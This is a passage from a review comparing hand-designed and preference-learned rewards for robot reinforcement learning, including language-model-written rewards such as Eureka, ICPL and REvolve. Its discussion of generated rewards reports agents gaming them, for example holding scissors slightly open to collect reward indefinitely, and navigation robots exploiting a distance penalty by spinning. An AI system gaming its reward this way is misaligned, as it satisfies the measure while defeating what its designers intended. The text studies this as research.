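Soft-TAC beat both alternatives in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. To teach fast driving, the researchers compared recorded laps by their times, which gave 1,429 comparisons without any human judgment of style. The model learned only the weight on progress along the track, and the rest of the reward stayed fixed. Soft-TAC set this weight to 7.0 and cross-entropy set it to 0.5, compared with a default of 1.0. Under cross-entropy, a minority of pairs that the model couldn't fit pulled the weight down until their effect balanced that of the other pairs. An engineer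 could have found the better value by trying a few larger numbers.

For aggressive and timid driving, the researchers ranked runs by collisions, departures from the track and attempts to overtake, which gave 118 comparisons. Two weights were free to change:

| Reward | Weight for overtaking | Penalty for collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | near 0 |
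| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | near 0 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 |

Agents trained on the aggressive Soft-TAC reward collided and left the track more often than those trained on the default reward, but they didn't attempt significantly more overtakes, and they didn't finish in a better position. Agents trained on the timid reward collided less, overtook less and finished further back. Few comparisons were needed to produce clearly different styles. However, the researchers measured success with the same indicators they had used to rank the runs, and no player judged whether the cars seemed aggressive or timid.

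### What a clip leaves out

People can judge a behaviour only by what they perceive, and video does not show torque or several other quantities that matter. Merk and colleagues note that their annotator could see the drone's path but not its energy use or the turning rates it commanded. The annotator's view also depended on the camera angle. A gripper that presses on a table with 50 newtons of force can look the same as one that presses with 5, and wear on a gearbox may not show for weeks.

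A reward model often receives the torques as inputs and could learn to penalise them, but viewers can't see torques, so their answers don't train it to do so. It may even learn to reward high torques by accident, as the Reacher model did with joint speed. An engineer can add a torque penalty in one line of code, or set a limit in the controller so that the motors never exceed it. A written term or limit is the better tool for anything that a sensor can measure but a viewer can't see.

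Researchers can also tell people what the clips don't show. In the user study of *CRED* (2026), participants compared routes for a robot that could drive over grass, and the researchers told them that routes over grass might use more energy. The clips didn't show energy use, so participants could consider it only because the researchers had thought to mention it.

People wearing a robot can feel some things about its behaviour that they couldn't see in a video. Both approaches have been used to control exoskeletons that help the wearer walk. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026) included metabolic energy in a hand-designed reward and trained the controller with a simulated human body that had 304 muscles. In simulation, the device cut the muscles' energy use by 13.8% compared with walking without it. Adding a shaping term for mechanical power reduced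 the saving to 8.8%, so an extra term can make a reward worse even when the reward already measures the right quantity. The controller also reduced the energy real users needed to walk, without being tuned for each person.

*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) relied on wearers' preferences instead. Its program tuned six settings in 20 rounds. The wearers' metabolic rate fell by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with unassisted walking, although the program was searching for the settings they preferred. These percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones, because one set comes from a model of muscles and the other from measurements on people. Comfort does seem to go with lower effort here. But users tire quickly when giving preferences, according to the survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026).

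### When people want different things

A single learned reward treats everyone's answers as if they came from one person. Suppose seven people in ten prefer a brisk walk and three prefer a slow one. The Bradley–Terry model fits these answers best with a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the brisk walk. The gap would be the same if all ten preferred the brisk walk but pressed the wrong key 30% of the time. An agent that maximises this reward always walks briskly, even if three of the ten people wanted a slow walk.

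Training a separate reward for each person avoids this but leaves little data for each one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, tried a compromise called PREC, which sorts users into a few groups and learns one reward for each:

1. A network learns how the robot moves from everyone's recordings, without using any judgments.
2. The program assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains that user's answers.
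3. It refits each group's reward to its members' answers, giving everyone else's a small weight so that a tiny group doesn't overfit.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, then trains one policy per group.

Researchers tested PREC on four simulated robots with 30 users, each of whom rated 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. When the ratings contained no errors, learning one reward for each of three or five groups of users gave higher average satisfaction than learning one shared reward or 30 individual ones. The least satisfied 30% of users also did better. These advantages mostly remained when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the ratings. Grouping still left some users dissatisfied. On Ant, satisfaction averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 across versions with two, three and five groups, but only 0.17 among the least satisfied users.

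The users were programs, each with its own weights for three measures, such as energy efficiency, posture and regularity of gait. Real people's preferences may not reduce to three measures, and they may change. Kim and colleagues also have a practical reason for using few groups. Medical exoskeletons need safety checks and clinical evaluation in the United States, and a manufacturer can check five policies more easily than one per patient.

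Hand-designed rewards can also suit users with different preferences. *PROMO* (2026) trains a single policy for the four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, with the weights for tracking, stability and efficiency as inputs to the policy. A user who wants efficiency can set the weights to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 without retraining. In tests on the real robot, with five trials in each of 12 conditions, the robot made longer, larger foot movements when tracking had the highest weight, and kept its feet low and its steps compact when efficiency did. Each user has direct control, but only over qualities for which an engineer has already written a reward term.

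### Robots among people

A convincing test would train the same algorithm once with a tuned, hand-designed reward and once with a reward learned from human comparisons, run both policies on the same real robot, and ask outsiders to rate the policies without knowing which is which. Merk and colleagues' drone experiment comes close but did not include outsiders. Studies of robots that move among pedestrians have involved outsiders, but they changed other things besides the reward.

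Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, describe the usual hand-designed reward for this task:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Collision | −0.25 |
| Distance d to a person below 0.2 | −0.1 + d/2 |
| Goal reached | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

If the distance d is in metres, a robot that passes 10 centimetres from someone loses 0.05 points, and one that passes at 21 centimetres loses nothing, however fast it is going. Robots can exploit such a reward by repeatedly turning through 180 degrees to avoid people, which makes them uncomfortable. The researchers instead trained a robot on human comparisons, tested it in simulation and with ten people around a physical robot, and concluded that it moved more naturally. But their robot also learned from human demonstrations, and some of the rival planners used different methods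 altogether, so the result can't be credited to the comparisons alone.

*NaviSTAR*, a follow-up by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), has the same problem. Its new planner got better ratings for comfort and naturalness, but it combined a learned reward with a new network for predicting how pedestrians interact, and either could have caused the improvement. The eight people who rated the robot didn't know which planner was in control. The walker experiment lacked this kind of blind rating.

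In *SPLC*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the reward more carefully, though in simulation. They trained three offline algorithms on the same recordings with different rewards and tested each policy on 500 cases. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

| Algorithm | Hand-designed reward | Learned from human labels | Learned from rule-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|
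| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

Human labels greatly improved results with one algorithm, made no difference with another and worsened results with the third, where the robot ran out of time in 31% of cases. Rule-based labels gave the best results with all three. A program produced these labels by preferring clips without a collision, then clips with more progress towards the goal, with an adjustment for time spent too close to pedestrians. An engineer wrote those rules, so the most successful method trained the agent on a hand-designed objective through a learned reward. Arrivals and collisions also don't measure whether pedestrians felt comfortable. The team tested its method on a real robot, which avoided five pedestrians, but didn't ask anyone to rate the robot's behaviour.

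Evidence from robot arms is similarly indirect. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a real Franka arm to press a bell, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Without guidance from human preferences, the arm rushed to make contact and often moved sideways near the bell, which could tip it over. With guidance, it came down from above. An operator provided this guidance by taking over the controls when the arm went wrong, and the program treated the operator's action as preferred to the arm's. The comparison was with a bare success signal, to which an engineer could have added a penalty for sideways movement.

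In an earlier study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), people taught a physical Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. They significantly preferred a robot trained on demonstrations and comparisons over one trained by inverse reinforcement learning. Both rewards were learned from people, so the study doesn't show how a carefully tuned hand-designed reward would have compared.

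## How can the two approaches be compared fairly?

Ratings by outsiders are slow and expensive, so most researchers score both kinds of agent with the benchmark reward. This makes experiments quick to repeat, but it assumes from the start that the benchmark reward is the correct one.

### A test the formula can't lose

In the standard experiment, a synthetic teacher answers comparisons from the benchmark reward, an agent learns from the answers, and the experimenter computes

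normalised return = (average return of the agent trained on comparisons) / (average return of an agent trained on the benchmark reward)

Both returns are totals of the same benchmark reward. The Control Suite walker that used only one leg scored the full 1,000 points. If a person's comparisons produce a walker that uses both legs and scores 950, its normalised return is 0.95, so the gait that people prefer counts as 5% worse.

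The experiment therefore tests whether an algorithm can recover a known formula. The main reason to ask people for their preferences is to convey a goal that nobody has written down, and the experiment can't show whether they can do that. It also doesn't count the time an engineer spent writing the formula.

A ratio above 1 can also mislead because it may only mean that the agent in the denominator learned badly. When returns are negative, the ratio rises as the agent trained on the learned reward gets worse. On Reacher, Muslimani and colleagues' agents averaged −23.3 with a learned reward and −3.5 with the default one, which would give a normalised return of 6.7.

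### B-Pref and its six teachers

Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref to make the synthetic test more realistic. They considered real people too slow for testing many algorithms, and a person's true reward isn't available for scoring the result. Two of their four tasks, walking on two legs and walking on four, come from the Control Suite. The other two, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole, come from Meta-World.

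Each teacher adds up the benchmark reward over a clip of H steps, with a weight γ that can shrink the earlier steps:

S = γ^(H−1) r₁ + … + γ r_(H−1) + r_H

It then chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between the two totals multiplied by β, a number that sets how consistent the teacher is. Each of the five imperfect teachers differs from the perfect one in a single respect:

| Teacher | Setting | Effect on the answers |
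|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β infinite, γ = 1 | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Random noise | β = 1 | Errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistakes | 10% error rate | Reverses one answer in ten, however obvious |
| Skipping | Minimum total | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Ties | Minimum difference | Calls two clips equal if their totals are close |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

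With β at 1, the random-noise teacher picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the clips' total rewards differ by 1, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. The short-sighted teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. The threshold for a tie rises as the agent improves. *RIME* (2024), which reuses these teachers, gives it as 10% of the average clip's total reward under the current policy. If a 1,000-step episode earns 600 points, an average 50-step clip earns 30, and the teacher calls any difference below 3 a tie.

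Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a PPO version of the 2017 method, with ten runs for each teacher. PEBBLE scored higher on most tasks, especially those with the robot arm. Wrong answers hurt performance most, and both methods often did poorly with the random-noise teacher and the one that made mistakes. Ties and skipped questions did little harm, and on the quadruped they led to better results than perfect answers, perhaps because a perfect teacher has to pick one clip even when two are almost equally good.

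The choice of which clips to compare also affected performance on the quadruped. The agent did best when the program selected pairs on which its reward models were uncertain, although the teacher judged more of those pairs to be ties. Choosing clips to cover as many different movements as possible worked no better than choosing at random.

All six teachers still work from the same formula. Random errors tend to average out as answers accumulate. But a person who marks down every one-legged walk disagrees with the formula in the same direction each time, and more answers reinforce that disagreement. None of B-Pref's teachers disagrees with the formula consistently in this way. Kim and colleagues still used B-Pref's error model in 2026 to add errors to the ratings of PREC's simulated users.

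### How people's answers differ from a program's

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) replaced a synthetic teacher with human ones, the researchers themselves, and kept the rest of the experiment the same. Unlike the standard reward model, which scores each step separately, the Preference Transformer takes the preceding steps into account and learns how much each moment of a clip should count. The table gives average scores over eight runs with an offline algorithm, measured by the benchmark reward or, for the robot arm, by success rate.

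| Tasks | Benchmark reward | Standard model, synthetic answers | Standard model, human answers | Preference Transformer, synthetic answers | Preference Transformer, human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 59 | 26 | 20 | 50 | 49 |
| Hopper and walker | 84 | 80 | 62 | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 77 | 73 | 78 | 75 |

On the hopper and the walker, the two models tie with synthetic answers but differ by 21 points with human ones, so a benchmark with only synthetic answers would not have shown the difference. However, about three-quarters of the standard model's decline comes from one set of hopper recordings, where its score fell from 63 to 12, with a standard deviation of 30 between runs.

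The human and synthetic teachers often disagreed. In one pair of clips, the synthetic teacher chose an ant that was closer to the goal but lying on its back, while the human chose the other ant. Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, which told the human teachers to mark down a walker that slipped, used only one leg or was about to fall, even if it had travelled further. The benchmark formula has no term for slipping or using one leg, so an agent that learned to avoid them gets no direct credit in the final score.

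*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from about 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers received instructions and five examples that experts had labelled and explained. The researchers also checked answers against a small set of expert labels and discarded those below an accuracy threshold. On one driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%. But such a filter discards answers from people who disagree with the experts about what good driving is, as well as from people who are careless.

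The next table averages their scores over nine sets of hopper, walker and HalfCheetah recordings, with three runs for each set.

| Offline algorithm | Reward network | Benchmark reward | Synthetic answers | Crowd answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple | 82 | 74 | 73 |
| IQL | Transformer | 82 | 70 | 69 |
| CQL | Simple | 78 | 51 | 50 |
| CQL | Transformer | 78 | 52 | 56 |
| TD3BC | Simple | 76 | 75 | 52 |
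| TD3BC | Transformer | 76 | 63 | 72 |

IQL performed almost equally well with crowd and synthetic answers. TD3BC scored 23 points lower with crowd answers than with synthetic ones for one network, and 8 points higher for the other. On the hopper recordings that caused most of the decline in Kim and colleagues' experiment, IQL with the simple network scored 87 with crowd answers and 70 with synthetic ones. That decline is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of human answers.

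Other results are also mixed. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with synthetic answers than with human ones, and the paper concludes that the two aren't interchangeable. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, four people without robotics experience judged clips from four Meta-World tasks, and their answers changed the scores by less than two points. Human answers aren't consistently worse than synthetic ones, but replacing one with the other can change which method looks best.

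In their driving experiments, Yuan and colleagues avoided circular scoring by counting successful manoeuvres instead of adding up the reward. Their hand-designed reward combined eight factors.

| Manoeuvre | Hand-designed reward | Synthetic answers | Crowd answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Handling a cut-in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 63% | 71% |

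Either approach could have won in this experiment, and on average they tied. The hand-designed reward did better on two manoeuvres, and the reward learned from human preferences did better on one. With only three runs per result, the average is weak evidence that the approaches are equal, but the experiment shows that a non-circular comparison is possible even in simulation.

### Recordings on which almost any reward works

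Many of these experiments train agents offline, from fixed recordings, and the final score may hardly depend on the reward in that case. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) replaced the rewards in 17 sets of recordings with zeros, or with the same constant at every step, and trained agents as usual.

| Recordings | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random actions |
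|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Ball in a medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

Shin and colleagues used an algorithm that imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. If every reward is zero, all actions get the same weight and the agent copies the recordings. Copying is enough for the hopper, because the recorded policy was already fairly competent. In the maze recordings, the ball travels to random places, so the agent needs a reward to learn which place is the goal. Only five of the 17 sets of recordings passed their test for depending on the reward.

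The algorithm may explain part of this result. With the true reward, it scored 4,096 on recordings of a partly trained HalfCheetah but only 468 on recordings of an expert one. An algorithm that uses expert data this poorly may not benefit much from any reward.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem with five other algorithms and about 16,000 agents. They replaced the true reward with zeros, random numbers or the true reward with its sign reversed. On several sets of hopper and walker recordings, some agents trained this way still performed well, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

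Li and colleagues explain this by the caution built into offline algorithms. Such an algorithm can't try anything out, so it treats situations missing from the recordings as bad. Because recordings of the hopper stop when it falls, they don't show what follows a fall, and the agent avoids falling even if its reward is wrong. Longer runs in these recordings also have higher returns, so an agent that only learns to stay in familiar situations gets a good score.

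This effect is weaker when the recordings show many different ways to avoid falling, as in the mixed practice runs of the hopper and the walker. It disappears on HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps. There, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

Much of the evidence on human comparisons comes from these hopper and walker recordings. In one test, Rajaram and colleagues reversed 40% of the human answers about walker recordings that include expert runs. The Preference Transformer's rewards then correlated at −0.14 with the benchmark reward, but agents trained on them still scored 94, compared with 108 for agents trained on the benchmark reward.

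Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on wrong rewards and reporting the results. Suppose an agent scores 84 when trained on the benchmark reward and 80 when trained on a learned reward. If the agent scores 75 when trained on a constant reward, the learned reward accounts for 5 of the 9 points that depend on the reward. If it scores 10 on a constant reward, the learned reward accounts for 70 of 74 points, which is much better evidence that the learned reward works.

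### Comparing rewards without training an agent

An agent may fail because of a bad reward or a bad learning algorithm, and it may succeed even though its reward is wrong about situations the agent never encountered. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If the way to A is later blocked, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

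Their alternative is EPIC, the distance between rewards that Tien and colleagues used in their study of misidentified rewards. It first removes potential-based shaping. Each reward R becomes

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If someone has shaped R by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the average contributes Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) and cancels it. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a collection of movements:

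distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Tien and colleagues reported a distance of 0.707 for their larger network, so its reward was essentially unrelated to the true reward on the trained agents' movements.

For environments with finitely many states, Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises the learned reward perfectly loses at most

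16 × K × (typical size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K is the largest ratio between how often the best policies make a movement and how often the collection contains it. With rewards of about 1 per step and γ at 0.99, an agent can earn roughly 100 points. Even with K at its minimum of 1, a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of 160 points, so the guarantee is useful only for very small distances. If the collection lacks a movement that one of the best policies makes, there is no guarantee.

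EPIC has another weakness with learned rewards. Its random draws pair states that no robot could pass between in one step, such as lying on the floor and standing upright. Reward models aren't trained on such jumps, so their outputs for them are arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) propose a distance in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that instead draws the next state from a model of how the robot moves. In two simulated environments, one with a robot arm, this distance predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC did. A large EPIC distance also doesn't prove that a reward is harmful. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later family of distances called STARC gives both lower and upper limits on the loss.

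Each of these distances needs a true reward for comparison, so it has the same circularity as the standard test. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers could train a stand-in for the true reward on a large set of human judgments. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can also compare a learned reward with a known one, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers it to training agents because it measures how a reward ranks all runs, not just the best ones. But an agent seeks out the runs that its reward ranks highest, so errors in ranking those runs matter most.

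Experimenters can test both a hand-designed formula and a learned network by measuring how often each agrees with held-out human comparisons, which does not require knowing the true reward. Merk and colleagues in effect did this for their drone and found that the formula matched its designer's choices only 60.7% of the time. However, the measure favours a network trained on the same person's answers. High accuracy also does not guarantee a successful agent, since Tien and colleagues' networks scored above 90% and still produced agents that failed.

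### Training a second agent on the finished reward

An engineer can reuse a hand-designed reward to train a new agent. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* tested whether a learned reward can be reused too. McKinney, Duan and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah agent and its reward model together, with a synthetic teacher. They then froze the reward model, trained a new agent on it from scratch with the same algorithm, and scored both agents with the benchmark reward.

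One experiment varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of comparisons, from one million to eight million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the first agent better but the second agent worse. The pattern held over ten reward models per setting, each used to train five new agents.

This is likely because a first agent with more practice soon runs well, so most comparisons concern good running. The reward model therefore learns little about how a clumsy cheetah improves, and a new agent starts out clumsy. The first agent avoided this problem because its reward model changed as it learned.

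Averaging several reward models may help. In a small grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned points for staying in the inner room, every new agent trained on an average of five models did at least as well as the original agent. With a single model, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many earned close to no points. The original agent had rarely visited the outer room, and a single model sometimes gave high rewards there by accident.

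These experiments used simple benchmark rewards, and longer practice didn't cause the same failure in the grid worlds. Still, retraining is an easy check because it requires more computing but no more human answers. This check matters less to someone who needs only one agent and can keep the original one.

### What a fair trial would hold equal

A fair comparison needs a task with no existing reward function, because otherwise the engineer already has the answer. It also needs several engineers and several people giving comparisons, because results vary between individuals. In the Lunar Lander study, one person's weights could have accounted for a group's average.

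If each approach gets ten hours of human work, the hours for the hand-designed reward should include the time the engineer spends watching failed agents and revising the formula. The hours for the learned reward should include writing instructions, building the interface, checking answers and tuning the algorithm, as well as collecting the comparisons. Earlier work also counts, such as a table of weights copied from another robot or a reward model pre-trained on 1.5 million comparisons.

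An engineer who revises a reward nine times uses ten training runs. Published preference learners often use settings that researchers chose by comparing benchmark scores, which also takes training runs. Both approaches should therefore get the same number of runs and simulator steps, and nobody should see scores on the final measure while tuning.

The engineer designing the reward and the people comparing clips should work from the same written description of the task. On Ant, the 2017 contractors probably did better than the synthetic teacher because of their instructions. If the engineer can read the robot's torques, the people comparing clips should see them too, perhaps as a graph beside the video.

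The experimenters would then freeze every reward, train new agents on each one with more than one algorithm, and show pairs of videos to outsiders who don't know which reward produced which agent. Kim and colleagues also hid the source of their clips, but they did the rating themselves and compared learned rewards only with one another. Sensors would have to measure energy use and contact forces, which raters can't see.

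If outsiders prefer one approach's agents 60% of the time, an experimenter needs about 200 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The judgments should cover agents from many engineers and many teachers, because from 200 ratings of the same two agents the experimenter would learn only which of those two agents people prefer.

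## What changes when language models write the reward or label the comparisons?

Language models can now do part of the work of engineers and of people who compare clips of movement. A model can write a reward formula, revise it after each training run, or judge pairs of clips. Someone still has to check whether the trained agent behaves as people wanted.

### Automating trial and error

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the designer's loop of training, watching and revising. They used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year:

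1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each of them.
3. A separate score, called the *fitness*, measures how well each policy does the task, for example how often it succeeds.
4. The program keeps the reward whose policy has the highest fitness and lists how the value of each reward term changed during training.
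5. GPT-4 uses this list to write 16 revisions, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

The list of term values helps because a single fitness score can't show which term is at fault. Suppose a walker's reward includes a posture term that stays at 0.99 throughout training. The term doesn't help the agent learn, so the language model can rescale or remove it. When Ma and colleagues withheld the list and gave GPT-4 only the fitness score, the average normalised score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

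Eureka was tested on 29 simulated tasks, 20 of which involved a pair of robot hands. The human-written rewards came from the researchers who had built the tasks. Eureka matched or beat them on 15 of the 20 hand tasks and on all nine others. The paper reports this total, 24 of 29 or 83%, as the share of tasks on which Eureka outperformed experts. The average normalised improvement was 52%.

Developers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to work with the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka benefited from a search that trained agents on 80 rewards per run, with five runs per task, and chose winners by the same fitness measure that the researchers used in the final comparison. The human-written rewards were fixed formulas, with no such search. Eureka's result is therefore good evidence that searching through hundreds of reward programs beats using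 the formula supplied with a task, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 designs rewards better than an engineer with the same amount of compute.

Eureka did better still when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study had similar difficulty with only four numbers to set.

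### How often generated rewards fail

A reward written by a language model can look sensible and still fail. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted two kinds of failure across 20 tasks with robot hands. Some rewards gave no useful learning signal, so both return and success stayed near zero. Other rewards could be collected without completing the task. In one task, the robot had to open a pair of scissors, and the language model added a reward for the scissors being open. The agent held them slightly open and collected the reward indefinitely.

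| Method | No useful signal | Gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP, a later method | 12.6% | 4.7% |

At Eureka's rates, a run that generates 80 rewards would contain about 17 useless ones and eight that agents game. Eureka can discard both kinds by their fitness scores, since a policy that never opens the scissors, for example, scores zero. It can therefore tolerate many bad rewards as long as the fitness score measures the task correctly. Without that score, a person has to notice which eight rewards the agents are gaming.

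Yang and colleagues tried to prevent these failures before training. They trained agents on 14 tasks with many different reward weights, estimated which reward terms affected success, and gave the language model the resulting map of causes. The model then wrote rewards for six new tasks without revision, and agents trained with them succeeded 85% of the time on average. When the model instead inferred the map from the task description, average success was 9%. The useful knowledge therefore came from the earlier training runs, which also took computing time. For comparison, one round of revision on a new task took about an hour on eight graphics processors.

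### People choose and the model rewrites

Eureka needs a fitness score, and for tasks such as driving well, writing one may be as hard as writing the reward. A score can also leave out things people care about. Ma, Liang and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 used the description to revise the reward. The resulting runner was slightly slower than the one trained with Eureka's original best reward, but its gait was more stable, and most of the 20 outsiders who compared the two preferred it.

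*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fitness score with a person's judgment. The language model writes six rewards, and a person watches a video of the agent trained on each one and picks the best and the worst. The model receives both reward programs and writes six more. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49.

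The table compares ICPL with PEBBLE. A synthetic teacher made the choices, and each number is the best result of five experiments. Higher is better, but the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | PEBBLE, 49 comparisons | PEBBLE, 15,000 comparisons | Generated rewards, no feedback | ICPL, 49 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| Humanoid | 3.7 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
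| Shadow robot hand | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.1 | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that their method needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, but most of that reduction comes from the language model's pretraining and the simulator code it is given. PEBBLE, the preference-learning baseline, has neither. The best of 30 generated rewards, with no feedback, beat PEBBLE with 15,000 comparisons on every task in the table. The person's 49 choices then added a smaller gain, most visibly on the ant and the Shadow hand. The person also has to wait several hours between rounds while six new agents train.

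Five volunteers repeated some of these tasks using videos alone. Their agents did about as well as those guided by the synthetic teacher, or slightly worse. The researchers left out a four-legged robot that had to follow random velocity commands, because viewers couldn't tell from a video whether it was doing so.

Human choices were most useful for a task with no reward formula, making a humanoid jump like a person. Most agents lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which gets the body off the ground. In the first round, a volunteer passed over this jump and chose an agent that tried to use both legs but never left the floor. A reward based on height would have ranked the one-legged jump higher. After several more rounds, the agent bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping, and 17 of 20 outsiders preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback.

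Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, collected more judgments and kept more of the rewards. GPT-4 either changes one term of a reward or combines terms from two rewards, and several separate populations evolve side by side. In each generation, ten people compare 20 pairs of videos each, and a chess-style Elo rating turns their choices into fitness. Seven generations therefore use 1,400 comparisons, as many as PEBBLE used for its locomotion tasks. New evaluators then compared the best policies from each method:

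| Source of the reward | Elo, humanoid running | Elo, robot hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human choices | 1586 | 1594 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1557 | 1522 |
| REvolve, written fitness score | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, written fitness score | 1434 | 1443 |
| Hand-designed reward shipped with the task | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve with human choices scored 179 points above the hand-designed reward on both tasks, which corresponds to winning about 74% of comparisons. The gap between the two versions of REvolve was about 70 points, or 60% of comparisons, and it better measures what human judgment added because both versions used the same search. These results are unusually relevant because the scores come from outsiders' judgments of the behaviour, not from a benchmark formula. However, the researchers ran each search only twice, and nobody revised the hand-designed rewards after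 watching the agents. Training one generation took about 24 hours on 16 graphics processors, so a full search took about a week.

### Six methods under the same conditions

By 2026 there were many such methods, but their developers had used different language models, tasks and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) presents BIRD, a benchmark that rebuilds 14 of them as settings of one program. The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 tasks, with ten from Meta-World, five from Gym's MuJoCo tasks, four from Assistax and two from HumanoidBench. In the Assistax tasks a robot arm does things such as feeding a person or scratching an itch, and in the HumanoidBench tasks a humanoid walks or crawls.

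Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Except with CARD, each search trained agents on eight rewards in each of five rounds. CARD trained only four agents in total and ran only on Meta-World and MuJoCo. Five of the methods, including Eureka, could use the benchmark's own reward or success signal. The sixth, RDA, relied on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to rate how much of the task each agent had completed.

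REvolve did best on every group of tasks except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. This version of REvolve used the benchmark's score in place of human choices, so its lead came from the search. None of the other methods consistently beat another. Later rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the language model mostly adjusted a reward's weights and seldom changed its structure.

On Meta-World, the rewards generated by Eureka, RDA and CARD moved slightly further from the benchmark's own reward over five rounds. Their EPIC distance from it was about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. This distance had almost no correlation with an agent's rank (−0.08), so rewards closer to the benchmark's did not train better agents.

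The researchers then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks by switching each one on in up to three of the methods. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the highest return under its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- ranking rewards by how often their agents succeed
- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation

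The other 26 showed no clear benefit. They included giving the model the simulator's source code, adding tips on reward design, asking the visual judge several times, and evolving separate populations as REvolve does. These results suggest that gains reported in one paper often don't carry over to other tasks and methods, though a choice may still help in the setting where it was first tested.

Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 variations on four Meta-World tasks and kept five simple additions that worked well together. For example, the model explains its design before it writes the code, and the judge sees the robot's state as well as pictures. ERA-S ranks rewards by the benchmark's signal, while ERA-U uses the visual judge. These two versions came first and second overall, even when the researchers excluded every task they had used during development.

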